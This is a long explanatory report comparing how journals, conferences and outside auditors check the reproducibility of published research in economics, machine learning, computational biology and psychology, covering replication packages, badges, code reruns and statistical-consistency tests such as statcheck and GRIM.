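The AEA Data Editor's newest totals for the lab, on an undated page, are 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports. In April 2025 Vilhuber gave 2,389 manuscripts and 4,440 reports. By these figures, the lab would have received about 400 more manuscripts but written only 30 more reports, which is hard to believe of a lab that handles about 400 articles a year. The data editor has probably changed how he counts one of the two, so it would be a mistake to treat the difference as a year's work.

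The lab wrote an average of 1.6 reports per manuscript on the newer figures and 1.9 on the older ones, and the data editor says that most papers need no more than two rounds. Second rounds are therefore common, and long disputes seem to be rare. The average probably understates the work on a typical research article, since it includes *Papers and Proceedings* articles (573 reports) and manuscripts still in progress.

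The number of rounds can't be read as a failure rate, because a package can go back for an incorrect dataset citation as well as for code that gives the wrong coefficient. The totals also combine papers whose code the lab ran with papers whose data it never saw. Anyone comparing the AEA's record with a conference's "Reproduced" badges would need to separate these cases first.

### Checks outside the association

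The Econometric Society, which publishes *Econometrica*, also reruns packages. Its *Prepare and submit your replication package* requires authors exempted from publishing their data to give the replication team the data or help the team obtain it. The AEA only asks authors whether they can provide a private copy.

The Econometric Society states in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that its reviewers do not look for coding errors, differences between what the code should do and what it does, or econometric mistakes. Vilhuber and colleagues accept that the AEA's check has the same limit, but argue that a complete package makes such mistakes much easier for other researchers to find.

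The AEA has begun to look for technical mistakes earlier. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, reported in August that the AEA's journals would use an AI tool called Refine on papers that have received, or may soon receive, an invitation to revise. Authors see the feedback and can choose which suggestions to follow, but they must make the changes that the data editor requires.

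A journal can also have an outside organization rerun the package. Cascad, a certification service, has an external reviewer check whether a paper's results reproduce. The Odum Institute does similar work. Both rely mainly on graduate students and professionals, while the AEA's lab relies on undergraduates. An outside certifier can serve journals that have no data editor, and Vilhuber lists cascad as one possible use of third-party checks.

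Other researchers check papers after publication. The Social Science Reproduction Platform is a website where students and researchers record their attempts to rerun published work, often as coursework. They score individual tables, figures and estimates from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no data or code are available, 5 means the result reproduces from cleaned data, and 10 means it reproduces from the raw data. *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis* (Brodeur, Sung and colleagues, 2025) summarises 411 completed attempts in economics. In 14% of the papers, all the key results the users examined reproduced from raw data, and in another 16% they reproduced only from cleaned data.

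In the minimum-wage paper, the researchers might have deleted some counties while cleaning the data, and a rerun from the cleaned file would not check that step. The AEA addresses this gap by requiring the cleaning code, but the lab can test that code only if it also has the raw data.

### What enforcement adds to a rule

Brodeur and colleagues contrast their 30% with a project that reran 110 recent articles, mostly from journals that conduct their own checks, and found a rate above 85%. The checks may not explain the whole difference, because the platform's figure includes papers with no available files, while the other project used data and code that authors had provided. Brodeur and colleagues also suspect that the platform's users, who chose their own papers, may have favoured ones that were easier to reproduce.

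Better evidence comes from a political-science journal that added a check to an existing rule. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* has required replication code since 2005, and in September 2012 it began reviewing the packages itself. Eubank (2016), in *Lessons from a Decade of Replications*, reports that of the first 24 empirical papers under review, only four had packages that needed no modification. The other 20 packages included code, as the rule required, but still needed changes. Some of these changes may have been trivial, and 24 papers is a small sample. But all 24 were under the same rule at the same journal, so differences between journals cannot explain the result.

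A larger political-science study, *Scaling Reproducibility*, found that the share of fully reproducible papers rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after journals adopted a transparency policy, but the policy change combined compulsory archiving with verification. Among papers with accessible packages, 94.4% reproduced, so missing or inaccessible files caused most of the failures. Missing files likewise caused 21 of the 30 failures in Chang and Li's study.

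A journal could therefore gain a lot by having an employee confirm that every package has arrived and contains data and code. Running the code finds fewer failures, but an editor would have more trouble noticing them any other way. Vilhuber and colleagues think a check would have found the problem in one retracted article before publication instead of two years later. They run the AEA's checks, so they are not neutral, but they acknowledge that the association is still discussing whether checking before publication is the most efficient arrangement.

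Brodeur and colleagues report that such checks are still far from universal, especially outside the most cited journals. Many economics papers have a replication package that no journal has run, and a reader may not be able to tell from the package alone whether a journal has run it.

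## What did audits of machine-learning papers find when they looked for working code?

Machine-learning conferences have no equivalent of the AEA's data editor. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 28 publication venues as of November 2025. It found neither artifact evaluation nor badges at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three of the largest conferences in the field. Most of the evidence about machine-learning code therefore comes from outside auditors.

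Some auditors count the details that papers report, such as dataset versions and training settings. Some write their own program from a paper's description and check whether it gives the same results. Others run the released code. These methods give very different success rates.

### Counting what papers report

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, surveyed 400 papers from IJCAI and AAAI, two leading AI conferences. The sample had 100 papers from each of four meetings between 2013 and 2016, according to Gundersen's slides for an *IJCAI19 Tutorial* (2019). The two researchers listed what another team would need to know about the method, the data (including its split into training and test sets) and the experiment (including the hardware, software and settings).

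No paper reported everything on the list. Papers reported only 20% to 30% of the items in each of the three groups. Gundersen later wrote that fewer than half of the papers stated the problem they addressed.

These papers are a decade old, and reporting has improved a great deal since. The survey also never tested whether the missing items prevented anyone from reproducing a result. Later papers sometimes quote its 26% figure as a reproducibility rate, but that figure is based only on documentation.

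### Rebuilding the method from the text

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reports how often he could reproduce papers without looking at the authors' code. Between 2012 and 2017, he tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large effects he accepted a looser match, such as a 300-fold speed-up where the paper claimed 700-fold. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

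Gundersen and Kjensmo regard a result reproduced with newly written code as more general than one reproduced by rerunning the original code, because a quirk of the original program can no longer explain the result.

Raff then tested 26 features of the papers and found that ten were related to successful reproduction. Papers were more likely to be reproduced if they specified their hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as how quickly the model learns) or had more tables, and less likely if they had more equations per page. Neither the year of publication nor the release of code made a detectable difference. The result for code is less surprising given that Raff was testing whether the text was sufficient without it.

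The strongest predictor was readability, which Raff measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation. A paper that is hard to implement will score badly on that measure almost by definition, so the finding is weak evidence that good writing helps.

Help from authors seemed to matter a great deal. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Chang and Li gained only seven economics papers by asking authors for help. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) points out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to reply, which may explain some of the gap Raff found.

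Raff did all the work himself and chose many of the papers because he wanted their methods for his own software library, so his 63.5% success rate is not an estimate for the whole field. Some papers described well-known methods that he could also learn from lecture notes. His failures are also hard to interpret. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false, and more often blamed ambiguous notation or a missing step. One of his successes took four and a half years of intermittent effort, so some of the failures may have needed more time.

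### What conferences began to ask for

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019, with three parts:

- A code policy said that the conference expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors had until the final version to provide it.
- A checklist asked authors whether they had reported such things as hyperparameters and error bars. They had to complete it when they submitted the paper and again for the final version.
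- A reproducibility challenge invited volunteers to choose accepted papers and try to reproduce them. Many took part as a university course project.

Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, found that 74.4% of accepted papers came with code, up from less than half the year before. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and 84 of their reports went through review. Pineau and colleagues chose not to calculate a success rate from these reports because most were too nuanced for a single score.

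Pineau and colleagues also surveyed the reviewers. In 5,298 responses, reviewers said that the submission came with code. In 2,255 of these they said they had looked at the code, and in 1,315 that it had helped. This is more interest than one might expect, since the reviewers were unpaid and nobody had told them to open the files. Reviewers called the checklist useful in only about a third of responses. Pineau and colleagues concluded that they did not yet have evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

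A later and much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for seven items, including code, open data and hardware. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but only 1.7% of papers in 2024 reported all seven items. The language model read the papers and not the repositories, so a broken link could still count as shared code.

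Coakley and colleagues argue that this trend began before the conferences adopted checklists. Their figures for code at NeurIPS support this, since the share of papers with code rose by about five percentage points a year both before and after 2019. The share that described their hardware, however, rose by less than one point a year before 2019 and by almost twelve afterwards. The checklist probably led authors to add a sentence about their machines, which takes far less work than preparing code for release.

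In 2026 the NeurIPS paper template still includes the checklist, which does not count towards the nine-page limit. The reproducibility challenge is now a conference track for papers accepted by the journal TMLR. Even in this track, NeurIPS "strongly" recommends that authors share their code but does not require it. The other main conferences had similar rules in November 2025, according to Siddiq and colleagues. ICML and AAAI used checklists, and ICLR encouraged authors to include a section on reproducibility. The language-processing conferences ACL and EMNLP had their own checklist.

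None of these rules involves running code. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out that an author who invented the results could still answer "yes" to every question. In 2024, NeurIPS tried an AI assistant that compares the answers with the paper's text. The comparison can reveal that an honest author forgot the error bars, but not whether the error bars came from real experiments.

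### Running the released code

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They calculated this from two success rates in another paper, without running any code. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) tried to reproduce 30 studies and succeeded with 86% of those that shared code and data and 33% of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and another 27% shared only data, so the estimate for that year is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64.

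The 86% is six papers out of seven, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 97%. Coakley and colleagues apply the figure to thousands of papers a year. Other attempts had much lower success rates. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* mentions a team that reproduced two of eight language-processing papers with open code and data, and Olszewski and colleagues got the claimed results from only 20% of the artifacts they found in security research. The rise in sharing is well established, but the 64% should carry little weight.

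The most detailed recent audit, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), examined 85 software-engineering papers that use commercial language models, all from the 2024 ICSE and ASE conferences. Of these, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided artifacts too incomplete to recover. The researchers limited their reruns to the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models, 18 of which appeared to have complete, runnable artifacts. They containerised the code and repaired what they could, without contacting the authors, and got five of the 18 to run.

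They repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500. They then calculated a 95% interval for each result from the repeats and checked whether the published figure fell inside it. The table gives one result from each paper.

| Task for the language model | Published figure | 95% interval from the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Translate Python programs into other languages (success rate) | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
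| Summarise Python code (score) | 16.38 | 14.51 to 15.49 |
| Write regular expressions (score for a correct first attempt) | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 |
| Detect security flaws (share of warnings that were right) | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Parse log files from Mac computers (score) | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 |

Angermeir and colleagues judged the last two of the five papers partly reproducible and the other three not reproducible.

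The test puts very different outcomes in the same category. The log-parsing result counts as a miss, although the reruns were within about 0.02 of the published score and slightly better. ACM's tolerance for small differences would probably cover it. The security result counts as a success largely because the reruns varied so much that almost any plausible figure would have fallen inside the interval. The translation result is a failure by any standard. In the code-summarising study, the conclusion changed as well. The paper's prompting method had beaten the simpler method, but in the reruns it did worse on two of the three programming languages.

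None of this shows a mistake in the original work. The translation paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They cannot tell how much of the gap comes from that choice.

The audit's evidence on badges is mixed. Eighteen of the 85 papers had ACM badges (a different group from the 18 that looked runnable), and 15 or 16 of these had the "Reusable" badge; the audit gives both numbers. A year after evaluation, eight of the "Reusable" artifacts did not meet ACM's requirements for that badge. Four were incomplete, three did not work and one had poor instructions. A preliminary check suggested that most of the artifacts had not changed since the conference. If so, the incomplete ones were probably incomplete when the committee approved them. Of the five papers whose code ran, three had passed evaluation and two had not. One paper in each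 group was partly reproducible, but five papers are too few to show whether badges predict results.

Siddiq and colleagues inspected a larger sample of 640 papers on language models in software engineering, from 2020 to 2025, along with their repositories, but did not run the code. Only 13.3% of the papers had none of the seven kinds of problem they looked for. Three kinds each affected about a third of the papers: unclear licences or restricted access, missing or incomplete code, and unspecified versions of models, data or software. The 13.3% may be too high. Siddiq and colleagues count missing prompts as a problem with the model, but they recorded model problems in only 59 papers while reporting that 199 did not give their exact prompts.

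Their counts for 2025 cover 34 papers with badges and 135 without. Problems with access or licences affected 18% of the badged papers and 46% of the others. Missing or incomplete code affected 21% and 34%. Unspecified software versions were more common among badged papers, affecting 50% of them and 39% of the others. This may be because an inspector can see that a software list lacks version numbers only if the authors have shared the list. But the difference also suggests that evaluators check whether an artifact works now and pay less attention to whether it will keep working.

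### Randomness, cost and withdrawn models

Incomplete files and missing version numbers are obstacles in every computational field. Some others are more specific to machine learning, and an auditor can work around most of them, though doing so has drawbacks.

A program generates the random numbers used in training from a starting value called a seed. If the authors publish the seed, a checker can repeat the same sequence. If they don't, the checker can train the model several times with different seeds and see whether the published score falls within the usual range. This is often the better test, because a checker who only reuses the original seed can't tell whether the score depended on a lucky one. Pineau and colleagues cite studies in which new methods proved no better than older ones once researchers tried other seeds. Papers often don't report this variation. In the 2019 checklist,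 researchers marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although they listed theory as the main subject of only 9%.

The same seed can still give different results on different hardware. Computers round numbers after each step of arithmetic, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and chips that do many calculations at once do not always add in the same order. These differences can grow over a long training run, and Gundersen and Kjensmo warn that rounding errors can affect results significantly. A container does not prevent this, because it preserves the software but not the chip. Auditors can repeat the run and allow a tolerance, or find the same hardware if the paper names it, but 572 of the 640 papers in Siddiq and colleagues' sample did not name their hardware. When one method beats another only slightly, repeated runs are still useful, though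 they may show only that the two are too close to separate.

Repeated runs multiply the cost of training, and even a single run may be too expensive. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one. Angermeir and colleagues only had to query existing models, but at about $30 a run they could afford just part of the translation study. Pineau and colleagues note that other teams reproduced AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the language model BERT within months of their release. Large training runs can therefore be checked, but not by most volunteers. Authors can help by releasing the trained model, which lets a checker repeat the tests without repeating the training. The checker can then confirm the model's score, but not that a new training method produced it.

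An auditor cannot rerun experiments on a commercial model that has been withdrawn. Researchers use these models through an interface controlled by the company, which can change or remove them. At least four of the 18 papers that looked runnable to Angermeir and colleagues depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn. The code-summarising study ran most of its experiments on one of these, *code-davinci-002*, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat those experiments, however good its files are.

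When a model changes but keeps the same name, the code still runs, and the auditor may not know that the model is different. Authors can reduce this risk by naming an exact version. OpenAI says its fixed versions stay stable, but Angermeir and colleagues could not test this because too few papers had named a fixed version.

Authors can also prepare for a commercial model's withdrawal by saving its responses. An auditor could then recalculate the scores, but would have to trust that the responses were genuine and complete. Siddiq and colleagues recommend that authors also test at least one open model, which other researchers can keep and run themselves. Auditors could still check those results after the commercial model was withdrawn. About half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined included no comparison with an open model.

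## What did audits of computational biology find when they ran the published code?

Programs in computational biology often need far fewer resources to run than those in machine learning. When Heather and colleagues reran eight simulation models of health services on two personal computers, half finished within an hour, and none depended on a commercial language model. Auditors in this field therefore avoid many of the obstacles that stop auditors of machine learning, but they have still failed often, usually because authors had left something out of the article or the files.

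### Gene data that nobody could find

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once. Researchers must clean and adjust the readings before comparing patients, so the result depends on many small processing steps. The result may also affect patients' care. In a 2006 genomics study, for example, Duke researchers claimed they could use such data to predict whether patients would respond to particular drugs, as Coombes (2012) recounts in *The need for publicly verifiable and reproducible data and analyses*.

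In *Repeatability of Published Microarray Gene Expression Analyses*, Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues (2009) chose one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce each one. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies, and could not reproduce the other ten.

Most of the failures came from missing data, although several journals already required authors to deposit microarray data. When the analysts had data, discrepancies arose mainly because the authors had not fully labelled it or had not specified how they processed it. For instance, a file might not show which samples came from treated patients.

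### Models rebuilt from printed equations

Many models in systems biology consist of ordinary differential equations, which describe how fast quantities such as a protein's concentration change. With the same starting amounts and parameters, these equations always give the same curve, so a failed reproduction cannot be due to chance.

BioModels is a public database whose curators try to reproduce each model before they mark it as curated. *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues, 2021) reports on their attempts to reproduce 455 models from 152 journals. For 389 of them, the curators typed the equations from the article into a standard file format and simulated them, without running the authors' code. For the other 66, the authors had supplied a file in that format, and the curators checked it against the article.

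A model passed if it reproduced at least one of the article's main simulation figures in software other than the original. Changing the software makes this test stricter than a simple rerun, but requiring only one figure makes it more lenient, because a model could pass with most of its results untested.

The curators reproduced 233 models (51%) directly from what the authors had provided. They reproduced another 40 by correcting errors themselves, such as a minus sign that should have been a plus, a misplaced decimal point or a concentration in the wrong units. They also tried to contact authors about 90 models, received replies about 27 and reproduced 13 with the authors' help. They could not reproduce the remaining 169 models (37%).

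The curators identified at least one fault in 99 of these, of which 52 lacked a parameter value, 44 lacked a starting concentration and 36 had inconsistent equations. They never found the cause for the other 70. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that the articles gave a wrong value or equation somewhere, which is harder for a reader to notice than a missing one.

The 40 repaired models suggest that many of these mistakes were in the article and not in the research. Once a curator had moved the decimal point, the model produced the published curve, so the authors' own program had probably used the right value, and anyone with that program could have looked it up. But sharing a file did not always prevent failure, since 29 of the 66 models that authors had submitted (44%) also failed at first. That rate is not far below the rate for the models that curators typed in, so the curators' typing probably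 did not cause most of the failures.

### Notebooks that a program reran

A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines text, code and the code's saved output. A program can rerun the code and compare the new output with the saved output, so an audit can cover thousands of notebooks without a person opening them.

For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, for papers that mentioned both Jupyter and the code-hosting site GitHub. Their software installed the packages each repository listed, or a standard bundle if it listed none. It then ran every code cell once, from top to bottom. They did this in 2021 and repeated it with a much larger collection in 2023.

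| Stage | Notebooks in 2021 | Notebooks in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Found on GitHub | 9,625 | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 8,160 | 22,578 |
| Selected for a rerun | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Packages installed | 2,684 | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 396 | 1,203 |
| Gave identical output | 245 | 879 |

The 879 notebooks are 3.2% of those found in 2023, 5.6% of those selected for a rerun and 73% of those that ran to the end. The 5.6% figure is the most relevant to someone who wants to use a published notebook. Most of the other 94% never produced a result to compare, so the figure does not mean that their results are wrong.

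It is unclear how many of the 15,817 notebooks came with a list of the packages they needed. Samuel and Mietchen write in their abstract that all did, but in the body they count only 11,818 notebooks in repositories with such a list.

In 2023, 9,100 notebooks stopped with an error. In 72% of them, Python could not find or load a package (*ModuleNotFoundError* or *ImportError*). In another 14%, it could not open a file (*FileNotFoundError* or *IOError*), often because the authors had not uploaded the data or because the code looked for a folder on their own computer. About 4% used an undefined name (*NameError*). The software recorded only the first error in each notebook. A notebook without its packages may also have lacked its data, so missing data was probably more common than these figures suggest.

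A notebook with an unlisted package may still run but give different output. Of the 324 notebooks that ran but gave different output, only one came with a package list, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that gave identical output. Without a list, the audit used whatever versions came with the standard bundle, and a newer version may calculate something differently. Random numbers could also change the output, as could running the cells in a different order from the authors. But Samuel and Mietchen see no reason why either should be so much more common in notebooks without a list.

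Two of the study's more encouraging conclusions are doubtful. The first is that reproducibility is improving. The share of finished notebooks with identical output rose from 62% to 73%, but as a share of all attempted reruns, identical output fell from 5.9% to 5.6%. The second is that the low error count for the journal *iScience*, 26 of 1,684 notebooks, is a sign of better reproducibility. But only 1,203 notebooks in the entire study ran to the end, so hundreds of the *iScience* notebooks neither raised an error nor finished. The software probably never ran them, perhaps because it could not install their packages.

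Some of the failures came from how the audit was run. The software ignored containers even when authors had supplied them, and nobody fixed errors that a person could have corrected in a minute. But fixing notebooks by hand may not make many of them reproducible. Samuel and Mietchen describe a smaller study that examined 22 notebooks from five biomedical papers, made some attempts at repair, and reproduced three.

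### Forty hours for each simulation

Heather and colleagues instead examined a few models in depth. The models were discrete-event simulations, which follow individual patients through events such as arriving, waiting for a bed and receiving treatment. Health services use these simulations to plan staffing and capacity.

The eight models came from articles published between 2015 and 2022, and all had public code in Python or R. For each article, at least two team members agreed on which tables, figures and numbers to reproduce, for a total of 63 items. One researcher then worked on the model within the 40-hour limit and could ask colleagues and the original authors for help. The team decided together whether each item matched, allowing for some random variation.

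They reproduced 49 of the 63 items, including every item from four of the articles. Two of those four took less than four hours each, and the other two took 12 to 15. The remaining articles took between 18 and 28 hours each, and the share of items reproduced ranged from one of eight to 16 of 17. None took the full 40 hours allowed, so a higher limit would probably not have changed the results much.

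All eight articles had public code, but only one had code for all its results. Seven compared scenarios, such as different staffing plans, and six of these omitted the scenario code, often providing only the basic model. In four articles, the parameters in the code differed from those in the text, often with a large effect on the output. Three articles had no random seed, so the researcher could not tell whether a mismatch came from chance or a fault in the code.

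Heather and colleagues estimate that only one of the eight would have qualified for ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge, which they interpreted as allowing only minor troubleshooting. None met the requirements for the "Functional" badge. The researcher therefore recovered many results that a conference committee would probably have given up on.

### Code available on request

Some journals have let authors share their code and data only on request. *Science* adopted such a policy in February 2011. *An Empirical Analysis of Journal Policy Effectiveness for Computational Reproducibility* (Stodden, Seiler and Ma, 2018) tested it on a random sample of 204 computational papers published afterwards.

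Only 24 of the papers showed readers where to find the materials, so the researchers emailed to request them for the other 180 and received something for 65. That gave them data or code for 44% of the sample. They judged 56 papers potentially reproducible, tried to reproduce 22 of these and succeeded with 21. From this they estimated that they could have reproduced about 26% of all the papers, with nearly all the rest ruled out before anyone ran a program.

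Heather and colleagues cite a study of simulation models in which requests for code succeeded even less often. The models' authors had stated in print that their code was available on request, but fewer than 1% of them replied, and some of those no longer had the code. These results support the American Economic Association's general refusal to accept offers to share code on request.

### What went wrong, and what a journal could catch

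The main obstacle differed between audits, partly because the auditors started with different materials. Missing data caused most of the failures in the microarray study. Undeclared packages were the most common problem in the notebook study, but in the simulation study they mainly slowed the auditors down. None of the eight articles specified every package version, and although a patient researcher could usually work out what the code needed, the same omission counts as a failure in an automated audit.

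Wrong parameters were more serious. The BioModels curators usually had only the article, so one misprinted value could make a model impossible to reproduce. Heather and colleagues had both the article and the code, so they could notice when the two disagreed, though they still had to decide which was right.

Of these problems, unreleased code is the hardest for an outsider to fix. A researcher can write the missing code when the article describes a scenario precisely, and Heather and colleagues did so in several cases. But if the description is vague, the new code may differ from the original in ways nobody can check.

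A journal could detect many of these faults with little effort. Samuel and Mietchen propose automated checks during peer review. Running the code once on a clean computer would reveal a missing package or file, but not a wrong parameter, such as 0.01 instead of 0.001, because the program would still run without an error.

Some evidence also supports checklists. Tiwari and colleagues scored 110 of their models on an eight-point scorecard, with items such as whether the parameters are listed and whether the code is public. The odds of reproducing a model were 4.6 times as high if it scored at least four points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 12.4). But they designed the scorecard after working on the same models, so it needs a test on new ones. Heather and colleagues found no relationship between reproducibility and three other sets of guidelines, but with eight models they could have detected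 only a very strong one.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The auditors selected and tested the work in different ways, so the 51% for systems-biology models and the 5.6% for notebooks do not show that the first field is nine times as reliable.

Stodden and colleagues included papers whose authors shared nothing, while Heather and colleagues chose only papers with public code. A review of 564 articles from 2019 to 2022 in the latter's field, healthcare simulation, found that only 8.3% shared the model's code. If half of those were fully reproducible and the rest of the 564 counted as failures, the success rate would be about 4%.

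The BioModels curators also favoured models that looked workable, so Tiwari and colleagues think they underestimated the problem. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice* repeats a much higher failure rate for similar models, more than 95% of over 1,200, from studies by BioModels and another repository. The original source is a personal communication, so the figure deserves little weight without an account of how the repositories defined failure.

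The time auditors spend on each paper also matters. Curators spent about a week on each systems-biology model, while nobody tried to repair the notebooks. In *Better reporting for better research*, Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues (2015) recall that the computational biologist Phil Bourne estimated it would take 280 hours to reproduce one paper from his own laboratory. Heather and colleagues had a limit of 40 hours.

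Help from authors can double an audit's success rate. In a psychology audit, *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, researchers reproduced the main results of 31% of 35 articles on their own and of another 31% after consulting the authors, so the rate is 31% or 62% depending on whether that help counts. The result can also depend on who does the checking. Heather and colleagues cite another psychology study in which independent checkers agreed only 56% of the time on whether results were reproducible.

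### Certifying a single run

Audits like these describe a field, but they are too slow or too crude to give readers a reliable verdict on each new paper. CODECHECK, Nüst and Eglen's certificate scheme, is a lighter alternative. Authors supply their code, data, instructions and a list of output files for the checker to compare with the paper. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that some certificates include comparisons with the original figures or tables.

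The checker only needs to get the code running once and does not have to judge the biology. This is enough to expose the most common faults found in the notebook study, because the checker's computer will not have the authors' packages or folders. Like a conference badge, a certificate is stronger evidence that the code ran when it was checked than that it will still run years later.

The certificates also can't be used to estimate how often published code fails, because they document successful checks, and authors who expect trouble may never request one. López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals award badges to papers whose results independent researchers have reproduced after publication. Besides running the code successfully, checkers would have to name the claims they tested and compare the results. But partial attempts would earn no badge, so a missing badge would be as hard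 to interpret as it is at EuroSys.

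## Can errors be found from the reported numbers alone?

A published article often contains numbers that depend on one another, such as a percentage and the two counts behind it. If these numbers are inconsistent, a reader can tell that at least one is wrong without seeing the code or data. Readers can therefore check papers whose authors shared neither, which most of the audits described so far had to count as failures or leave out. Psychologists developed the best-known tests, partly because their journals report statistics in a standard form that a program can read.

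### Recomputing a p-value

Much of psychology relies on tests of whether a difference could easily have arisen by chance. Researchers report a test statistic, which compares the size of the difference with the variation in the data; the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the number of participants; and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if p is below .05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it.

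Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote statcheck, a free program that checks reported p-values automatically. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues explain how it works in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Suppose an article reports "t(28) = 1.95, p < .05", where 28 is the degrees of freedom and 1.95 is the test statistic. statcheck converts the article to plain text and searches for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes. It then recalculates the p-value from 28 and 1.95, assuming a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction. The result is .061, which is not below .05, so statcheck flags an inconsistency. It also labels the inconsistency "gross" because the article reports a significant result but the recalculated p-value is not significant.

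Statcheck allows for rounding. The unrounded test statistic could be anything from 1.945 to 1.955, but p would still be about .06. If the article had reported "t(28) = 2.0", statcheck would not have flagged an error, because the unrounded value could be as high as 2.05, which gives p = .0498.

The flag on 1.95 could still be a false alarm. The researchers may have predicted the direction of the difference and used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in that direction. The p-value is then half as large, about .031, and "p < .05" is correct. statcheck allows for a one-sided test only if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears somewhere in the article. If the researchers used a one-sided test but didn't say so, statcheck flags a correct p-value, although they did leave out something readers need to know. The rule can also make statcheck miss a real error in a two-sided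 test, because one of these words may appear elsewhere in the article.

Nuijten and her colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals, and it could read 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Because a typical article contains many tests, the rates for individual p-values were much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%. Most of the errors looked accidental, since nobody gains much by reporting .37 instead of .38. But gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%), which may indicate a bias. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, also found a high rate, with little difference between journals or over time.

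When a check flags reported numbers as inconsistent, only someone with the original output can tell which number is wrong. For example, if an author types "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001" when the test statistic was 12.03, the check flags the result even though the p-value is right and the conclusion stands.

### Means that cannot exist

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks whether a reported mean is possible given the number of answers. Suppose 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the article reports a mean of 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. To two decimal places, a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so a mean of 5.19 is impossible.

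An omission can cause a false alarm here too. If one person skipped the question and the article doesn't mention it, 27 answers totaling 140 give a mean of 5.185, which rounds to 5.19.

GRIM also loses power as samples grow. With 28 answers, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so GRIM would catch most random errors. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal value is possible and GRIM can catch none. Averaging several questions for each person has the same effect, because it multiplies the number of answers.

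*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) examined 260 recent psychology articles but could apply the test to only 71. Of these, 36 seemed to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. Some authors supplied their data, which showed that three articles needed extensive corrections.

Other tests extend the idea to standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. Jordan Anaya's GRIMMER test checks whether a reported standard deviation is possible for whole-number data. SPRITE searches for sets of answers that would produce the reported mean and standard deviation, to show what the data might have looked like. If no such set exists, at least one of the reported numbers is wrong. For example, 28 answers from 1 to 7 with a mean of 5.18 cannot have a standard deviation of 3.5, because the largest possible value is about 2.75.

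The arithmetic behind GRIM also applies to a machine-learning model's accuracy. On 200 test cases, accuracy can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so 84.3% is impossible for a single run but possible for an average over five runs. A checker would therefore first have to find out how many runs the authors averaged.

### Fifty thousand reports on PubPeer

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a colleague of Nuijten's who had worked on the psychology study, used statcheck on a much larger scale. Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* describes the plan to scan just under 700,000 results and post the reports on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, often anonymously. The reports began appearing in late August.

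Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist, received statcheck reports on two of his papers and went through them line by line in Schmidt (2016), *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*. In the first paper, statcheck had read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18, of which 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In the second, 1 flag was a real mistake and 16 were false alarms.

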